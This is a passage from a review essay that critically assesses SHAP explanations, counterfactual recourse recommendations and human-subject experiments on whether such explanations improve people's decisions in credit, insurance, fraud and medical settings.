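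Watson gives the example of two diabetes patients, Bert and Ernie, with identical medical records. Bert prefers a low-fat diet because he can't imagine giving up bread and pasta, while Ernie loves meat and prefers a low-carbohydrate diet. Bert's attributions are 95 for body mass index and 29 for blood pressure, while Ernie's are 43 and 67. Watson considers low-fat diets slightly better for weight loss but says low-carbohydrate diets also lower blood pressure, so each man's explanation supports the diet he already preferred.

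Taste is a good reason to choose a diet, especially one the patient has to keep up. But the model is the same for both men, so the same fall in blood pressure would change their predictions equally. The attributions differ only because the men have different reference groups, and a patient who read his attributions as medical facts about himself would be misled.

The reward also has a more serious flaw, which is that an explanation can earn a higher reward by exaggerating. In Watson's example, a 21-year-old Black defendant is considering suing the makers of COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending. Suing is worth 5 if the program is biased and −1 if it is not, and doing nothing is worth 0. If p is his probability that the program is biased, the expected reward for suing is 5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1. He starts with p = 1/2, so suing is already the better choice, with an expected reward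 of 2. The rational attributions and ordinary SHAP values both lead to the same decision, but Watson prefers the rational attributions because they raise p, and with it the expected reward. An explanation that exaggerated the bias would raise both further.

A user who reasoned well would discount an explanation chosen because it was encouraging. To do so, she would need to know how likely each set of attributions would be if the program were biased and if it were not. Albini and colleagues object that Watson gives no concrete guidance on how to update the reward after seeing the attributions, or on how to choose the reference group. Watson accepts that the choice of candidate groups depends on the context, and suggests that users who cannot state exact utilities could rank the explanations instead.

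### Dividing the effect of a recommended change

*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) starts from an existing counterfactual. Given the model g, the present record x⁰ and the recommended record x¹, the method divides the gain g(x¹) − g(x⁰) among the features that changed. It separates what each feature contributes alone from what groups of features contribute only in combination.

Ordinary Shapley values split the effect of each interaction equally among its features. Aumann-SHAP instead divides every feature's move into small steps and treats each step as a player. If r is the part of the gain that arises only when all the features in a group move, then for a smooth model feature i's share approaches

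∫₀¹ ∂r/∂tᵢ (τ, …, τ) dτ

as the steps shrink. Here tᵢ is the fraction of its move that feature i has completed, and τ is the common fraction when all the features move together.

The interaction x₁x₂² rises by 1 when both features go from 0 to 1. Along the diagonal, where both features equal τ, the rate of change is τ² for x₁ and 2τ² for x₂, so their shares of the gain are 1/3 and 2/3. The equal split would give each 1/2. Belahcen and Mussard call 1/3 and 2/3 the ground truth and the equal split biased. But the 1/3 and 2/3 shares are correct only if the features move together at the same rate. If x₁ moved first and x₂ afterwards, the whole gain would occur while x₂ was moving.

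This is the calculation behind Integrated Gradients, applied to each interaction separately. For a smooth model, a feature's shares add up to its Integrated Gradients attribution with x⁰ as the baseline. Belahcen and Mussard add the breakdown by interaction, a fast way to compute it for small groups, and a version with finite steps that also works for decision trees. The new split doesn't change the attributions for the credit model 10a + 20ab, because the job and the guarantor have identical roles in the interaction and each get 10 points from it under either rule.

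On German credit data, Aumann-SHAP ranked the changed features differently from the equal split for 17 of 138 applicants (12.3%). For one applicant, a search method found four changes that together raised the score from 0.14 to 0.80. The equal split gave credit history 0.18 of the gain and loans held elsewhere 0.13. Aumann-SHAP gave them 0.09 and 0.11, which reversed their order. Belahcen and Mussard say such a reversal affects which change a client should make first. But the search had found only that all four changes together would succeed, and the shares do not show whether one change would be enough.

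Their medical example has a similar difficulty. They compare a patient without heart disease with one who has it, and study an interaction between cholesterol and two exercise-test measurements. The interaction adds 0.0103 to the predicted risk. Aumann-SHAP gives cholesterol a share of −0.0044, and they call it a suppressor and say that an equal split wrongly makes it look like a driver. But an interaction vanishes if any of its features keeps its starting value. Returning cholesterol alone to its starting value would therefore remove the whole 0.0103, although the negative share suggests that doing so would raise the risk.

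Belahcen and Mussard rely on the search method to ensure that a person can carry out the recommended changes, so Aumann-SHAP can explain an impossible recommendation as precisely as a practical one.

### Two explanations for one policyholder

Fernandes Machado and Huang directly compare SHAP with recommended changes, using a model trained on 57,832 Florida flood-insurance claims. The model predicts the loss ratio (damage divided by insured value) for policyholders who make a claim. A policyholder can change three of the model's eleven features: whether the building is elevated, what kind of basement it has, and where the contents are kept.

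One policyholder has a crawlspace below ground, a building that is not elevated, and all the contents on the lowest floor. The predicted loss ratio is 0.40, against an average of 0.32. Six of the ten largest SHAP entries concern things the owner cannot change, such as the building's age, or cannot know in advance, namely the cause of the damage. The other four add up to about −0.002. The researchers set a target of 0.36 and give four examples of recommendations that meet it:

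| Recommended change | Predicted loss ratio | Upper bound (80% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Elevate the building and remove the crawlspace | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Elevate the building | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Turn the crawlspace into a finished basement and move some contents upstairs | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Turn the crawlspace into a finished basement and elevate the building | 0.17 | 0.38 |

In both explanations, the basement matters most among the features the owner can change. A basement entry has the largest absolute SHAP value, and three of the four recommendations involve changing the basement.

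The sum of −0.002 is a slightly unfair summary of SHAP, because positive and negative entries cancel out and they were not designed to measure possible savings. Elevation gives a cleaner comparison. Its SHAP entry is +0.013, but elevating the building and changing nothing else lowers the prediction by 0.13, ten times as much. An owner who had only the SHAP list could easily dismiss elevating the building.

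The recommendations also need checking. The first takes more work than the second and achieves less. A finished basement seems an odd defence against floods, and the ratio could fall because the insured value rises rather than because damage falls. For another policyholder, the model predicted a smaller benefit from elevating the building than from moving the contents, which Fernandes Machado and Huang suspect reflects the small share of elevated buildings in the data (14%). They present the comparison between SHAP and the recommendations as an illustration. It covers a single policyholder, so it cannot show how often the two would differ this much.

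The last column comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses the model's errors on held-out cases to put a range around each prediction. On average, ranges built at 80% confidence contain the true outcome at least 80% of the time. The model predicts that each change would meet the target of 0.36, but all four upper bounds are above it, so the predictions are too uncertain for the insurer to rely on.

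### Objections to recommending changes

One person may have hundreds of counterfactuals, and a program that reports only the nearest omits the rest. Given the errors in the data and the model, Watson doubts that a tiny difference in distance is a good reason to prefer one counterfactual to another. He summarises them with Shapley values because a long list would overwhelm most readers. A short flipset seems the better compromise for an applicant, because it lists alternatives separately instead of averaging them.

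Offering several options also helps with the objection that the same change is harder for some people than for others. By default, Ustun and colleagues treat a shift of one percentile as equally difficult for every feature, though an expert can adjust this. But no expert knows that one applicant would enjoy a degree course and another has to care for a parent. If the bank shows each of them several options, they can choose without stating their utilities. This doesn't help someone who can't afford any of the options. Fernandes Machado and Huang note that elevating a house takes capital, so equally valid recommendations may be worth less to poorer policyholders.

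Retraining is a harder problem. Ustun and colleagues define recourse for a fixed model, and Fernandes Machado and Huang don't consider changes to the model in their comparison. An applicant who spends a year following the advice may face a new model, and König and colleagues found that counterfactual recommendations often failed after retraining. Ustun and colleagues suggest actions with a safety margin, in case other features change unnoticed. A margin could also cover a small change to the model, but only a promise from the bank to honour its advice would protect her from a large one. The bank could limit that promise to, say, a year, and to actions for which it has evidence that they make repayment more likely.

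The nearest approved record may also describe a person who could not exist. Watson, like Albini and colleagues, avoids this by drawing references from real cases, although an unusual applicant may have few approved people near her. Even with real references, an action can have side effects on other features. Ustun's x + a assumes that only the listed features change, which is why Karimi and colleagues calculate the consequences of an action first.

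Fernandes Machado and Huang also require the upper bound from conformal prediction to meet the target. They tested this on 1,000 drivers from a synthetic data set, using four search methods to find changes that would lower the predicted number of claims. Depending on the method, only 0.2% to 3.8% of the recommendations passed at 80% confidence. Compared with recommendations made without the requirement, those that passed had larger predicted benefits and changed more features (an average of 2.7 instead of 1.4).

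The guarantee behind this test limits the share of all policyholders who have an accepted profile and still exceed the target. At 80% confidence, the limit is 20%. If only a tenth of policyholders had accepted profiles, all of them could exceed the target and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee also applies only to people who already have the recommended profile. A driver who stops braking hard on the insurer's advice may still have more accidents than drivers who never braked hard.

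## Whether people decide better with SHAP

SHAP values can help someone make a decision even when they are a poor guide to what changing a feature would do. A fraud analyst, for example, has to judge whether an alert is right, not change anyone's features. A list of what drove the score might help her notice that the alert is wrong. Researchers can't settle mathematically whether it does, so they have to show people SHAP values and count their mistakes.

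### An audit of eight Shapley variants

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026) compared eight ways of filling in absent features. Several of the researchers work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. Two of the methods used a single baseline, either zeros or each feature's average. Three ignored the known features: one drew the absent features evenly from a range ("uniform"), another took them together from a real case (the marginal rule), and the third drew them one at a time from the data. The sixth method was the conditional rule. The seventh used counterfactual cases found by a search, and the eighth used existing cases whose scores fell within a chosen range.

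Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, though 25 already knew Shapley explanations. Together they reviewed 3,735 cases from five data sets on maternal health, two kinds of credit, incomes and real card payments. The screen showed the model's risk score, the raw data, a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". Some randomly chosen cases had no explanation. Participants chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

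The first three columns of results below are odds ratios, so 1.5 means the odds were 50% higher. Clarity is compared with the average variant, and everything else is compared with no explanation.

| Variant | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear | Median review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | × 1.16 |
| Average baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | × 1.03 |
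| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | × 1.11 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | × 1.01 |
| One feature at a time | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | × 1.06 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | × 1.05 |
| Counterfactual search | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | × 1.00 |
| Chosen score range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | × 1.04 |

No variant reliably improved accuracy, and none made the typical review faster. The average baseline, the conditional rule and the counterfactual search clearly increased confidence. The increase with the marginal rule, which Kernel SHAP approximates, was small enough to be due to chance, so the claim in the paper's abstract that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is too strong.

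The accuracy figures are also imprecise. The best-performing variant had an odds ratio of 1.19, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7 based on the published standard error. For a reviewer who is right 75% of the time without an explanation, that means an accuracy between 71% and 84% with one. The audit therefore found no benefit but did not rule out a useful one. It also had only five professionals, too few to show whether experts differ from everyone else.

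The two variants that raised confidence most, the conditional rule and the counterfactual search, were also estimated least accurately. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the Shapley values so that they could produce explanations within milliseconds. For six of the variants, the estimated top feature matched that of a slower, more accurate calculation in at least 80% of cases. The figure was 63% for the conditional rule and 53% for the counterfactual search.

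The audit also tested the scores that researchers often use in place of experiments with people. One measures how concentrated an attribution is on a few features. Another measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain as features are removed, starting with the top-ranked. None of these scores was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and concentrated attributions were associated with lower confidence. The zero baseline did best on the removal test, yet participants found it the most confusing variant.

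Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that such scores are poor guides to usefulness. Their analysis supports this only for clarity and confidence, the two outcomes they tried to predict from the scores. They did not try to predict accuracy, and would have had little to predict, since no variant reliably changed it.

### Earlier warnings

In an earlier study, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), 159 people judged whether a model's alerts were correct. Their performance also did not differ significantly between alerts with a SHAP explanation and alerts without one. The explanations influenced how participants reasoned, but the model's confidence score remained a leading source of evidence.

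In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197 to study how they used SHAP and a type of additive model that people can read directly. Few participants could accurately describe what the plots displayed, and many trusted the tools more than they should have.

For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 26 doctors and policy researchers who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. None understood the inner workings of SHAP, but 21 looked at the sign of an attribution, for instance to see whether salary counted in favour of a loan. This is a sound use of the sign, as long as nobody reads it as the effect of a higher salary.

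Almost all of the 26 people disliked having no measure of how accurate an explanation was, and 25 wanted to talk with the model and ask follow-up questions. Researchers have since tested this kind of conversation.

### Agreement without better judgement

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people assessed ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then saw the model's advice and decided again. One group saw only the advice. The others could also consult five explanation methods, including SHAP, through a dashboard or one of three chatbots. Because SHAP was offered alongside other methods, the experiment cannot isolate its effect, but it shows what happens when people can ask for as much explanation as they like.

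Agreement with the model rose sharply. To see why that is not an improvement in itself, note that a person can reach a correct yes-or-no decision in only two ways, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out: by following correct advice or by overriding wrong advice. Let p be the share of cases in which the model is right. Let a be how often the person agrees with it when it is right, and b how often she agrees when it is wrong. Then

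accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

Suppose an explanation makes a user agree with a model 10 percentage points more often, both when the model is right and when it is wrong. If the model is right 70% of the time, her accuracy rises by 7 − 3 = 4 points, although she has become no better at telling good advice from bad. If the model is right half the time, her accuracy does not change.

In He and colleagues' experiment, the model was right in 70% of cases, so we can calculate a and b from the published averages for accuracy and agreement. The last two columns below show the results.

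| Group | Accuracy | Agreement | Agreement when the model was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Scripted chatbot | 67% | 89% | 90% | 87% |
| Chatbot that examined the user's own reasons | 64% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Chatbot run by GPT-4 | 63% | 89% | 87% | 93% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and every group did worse than the model would have done alone. All four interfaces raised agreement with wrong advice by at least 15 points. When participants had started with the right answer and the model contradicted them, those who saw only the advice kept their answer 57% of the time on average, compared with 11% in the GPT-4 chatbot group, the lowest rate of any group. The average session lasted 22 minutes with advice only and between 34 and 62 minutes with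 an interface.

One of the chatbots applied Miller's idea of evaluative AI by comparing the explanations with the reasons the user had given for her first decision. It did no better than the other chatbots.

An experiment closer to ordinary SHAP use had a similar result. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw no explanation, and others saw each feature's importance as highlighting in the data table, as text or as a bar chart. The text and bar charts used SHAP values.

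When the AI contradicted their first choice, participants who saw a bar chart had 4.9 times the odds of switching to its answer, compared with those who saw no explanation. Participants who read a text explanation had 6.5 times the odds. But people with no experience of AI who read the texts switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). People with experience resisted the texts better, but not the bar charts. When they saw a bar chart, they switched 59% of the time when the AI was wrong and 53% of the time when it was right.

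These figures come from an exploratory analysis, and the ratios are very uncertain (for the bar chart, the 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 20.7). The groups with highlighting or no explanation had also taken part in an earlier round with a different, scripted AI, so some of the difference may be due to the suggestions themselves. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after people saw the AI's answer, slightly below the 73% they would have reached by copying it every time.

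A rise in confidence is no better evidence that SHAP improves decisions. People would benefit from becoming surer of their correct decisions and less sure of their mistakes, because they could then ask a colleague about the doubtful cases. If they become surer of every decision, they have less reason to ask for a second opinion. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when participants saw an AI's answer. Adding various kinds of explanation raised their confidence but did not improve accuracy further.

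For the same reason, trust ratings cannot replace a test of decisions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports increased their trust in a heartbeat classifier. If the classifier is wrong about a patient, that trust could make a doctor less likely to catch the error.

### An experiment with a benefit

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, found a way to make SHAP more useful. They asked 421 people to each guess the prices of 12 houses, then revise their guesses after seeing a model's predictions. More accurate participants could win a larger bonus. One group saw only the predictions, another also saw SHAP values in dollars, and a third saw the same SHAP values with some features highlighted.

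The highlights came from a second Shapley calculation, in which v(S) was how much a prediction based on the features in S would help an ideal decision-maker who already had people's own guesses. A feature can strongly affect the model's prediction but score low on this measure because people have already taken it into account.

To make sure that the model had something to add, the researchers disguised two features. The year of remodelling and the quality of the materials appeared only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", on altered scales. One model used them and the other did not. With the first model, people's average error fell by the following amounts when they revised their guesses:

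| Display | Fall in error (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 | 5.50 to 6.42 |
| Prediction and SHAP values | 5.88 | 5.47 to 6.28 |
| Prediction, SHAP values and highlights | 6.94 | 6.50 to 7.38 |

Ordinary SHAP values made no difference, while the highlights improved the revision by about one point. This preregistered experiment measured the accuracy of decisions, so it is the best evidence here that a Shapley explanation can help. But with the second model, which had no information that participants could not use themselves, the highlighted display reduced the error by 5.31 points, less than the average of 5.96 over all three displays. Guo and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, and the method needs a record of people's unaided decisions.

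The same principle may explain why results differ between tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments on AI advice about texts. In one, on spotting deceptive texts, all three types of explanation reliably improved participants' decisions. The paper found that the two tasks differed greatly in how much the explanations could improve on decisions made without them. The deception result is evidence that explanations can help, but not that SHAP explanations in particular do.

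### Could training and better displays remove the errors?

A defender of SHAP can blame many of these failures on the users and the charts, and argue that data scientists who misread a plot should be taught to read it. Some studies of clinicians support this. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* concluded that clinicians did not understand SHAP values well enough without a spoken explanation. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, most of the heart specialists interviewed thought SHAP excellent for a quick overview, but several also wanted counterfactual explanations when a prediction seemed uncertain. Using SHAP for the overview and adding counterfactuals for uncertain cases would suit what SHAP values can and cannot show.

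How an explanation is displayed also affects how people respond to it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) found that self-reported understanding and trust often depended more on an explanation's format than on its content. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), adding text suited to the context raised average clarity ratings from 1.55 to 3.28. For images, people correctly guessed a model's answer 89.7% of the time with the redesigned display in *MorphoSHAP* (2026), compared with 81.6% with an older SHAP display. The last result measures performance, but as in the simulatability tests, people did not have to judge whether the model was right.

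The evidence on training has the same gap. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* describes a hospital that gave nurses an hour of training. Afterwards, 82 of 156 regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their shifts. Those who looked more often were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.456), but satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. The study also did not check whether nurses read the explanations correctly.

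Better displays also help only if people read them. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. All of them had already chosen the answer the AI then suggested, so they had little reason to read further. In general, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. An explanation is therefore least likely to help people catch a mistake when they and the model have both made it.

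Training may well stop people from misreading SHAP values, but it is less likely to make them better at judging predictions. Most participants in the 2026 audit already knew Shapley explanations, and their accuracy did not measurably improve. Even someone who reads a SHAP chart perfectly can't tell whether a score is wrong without information the model lacks, such as why asthma patients survived pneumonia more often. Training also would not protect people from a dishonest developer. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that a developer can build a model whose SHAP explanations hide what drives its decisions.

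All these experiments on decisions put participants in the position of the analyst or the loan officer. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal may need less from an explanation. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what explanations the GDPR requires, experts found SHAP plots confusing, and two called them potentially misleading. They still thought the plots partly suitable for contesting a decision, because customers would know where to inquire further. One said that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". A study could test these opinions by giving refused applicants SHAP values and counting how many find a real error in their records.
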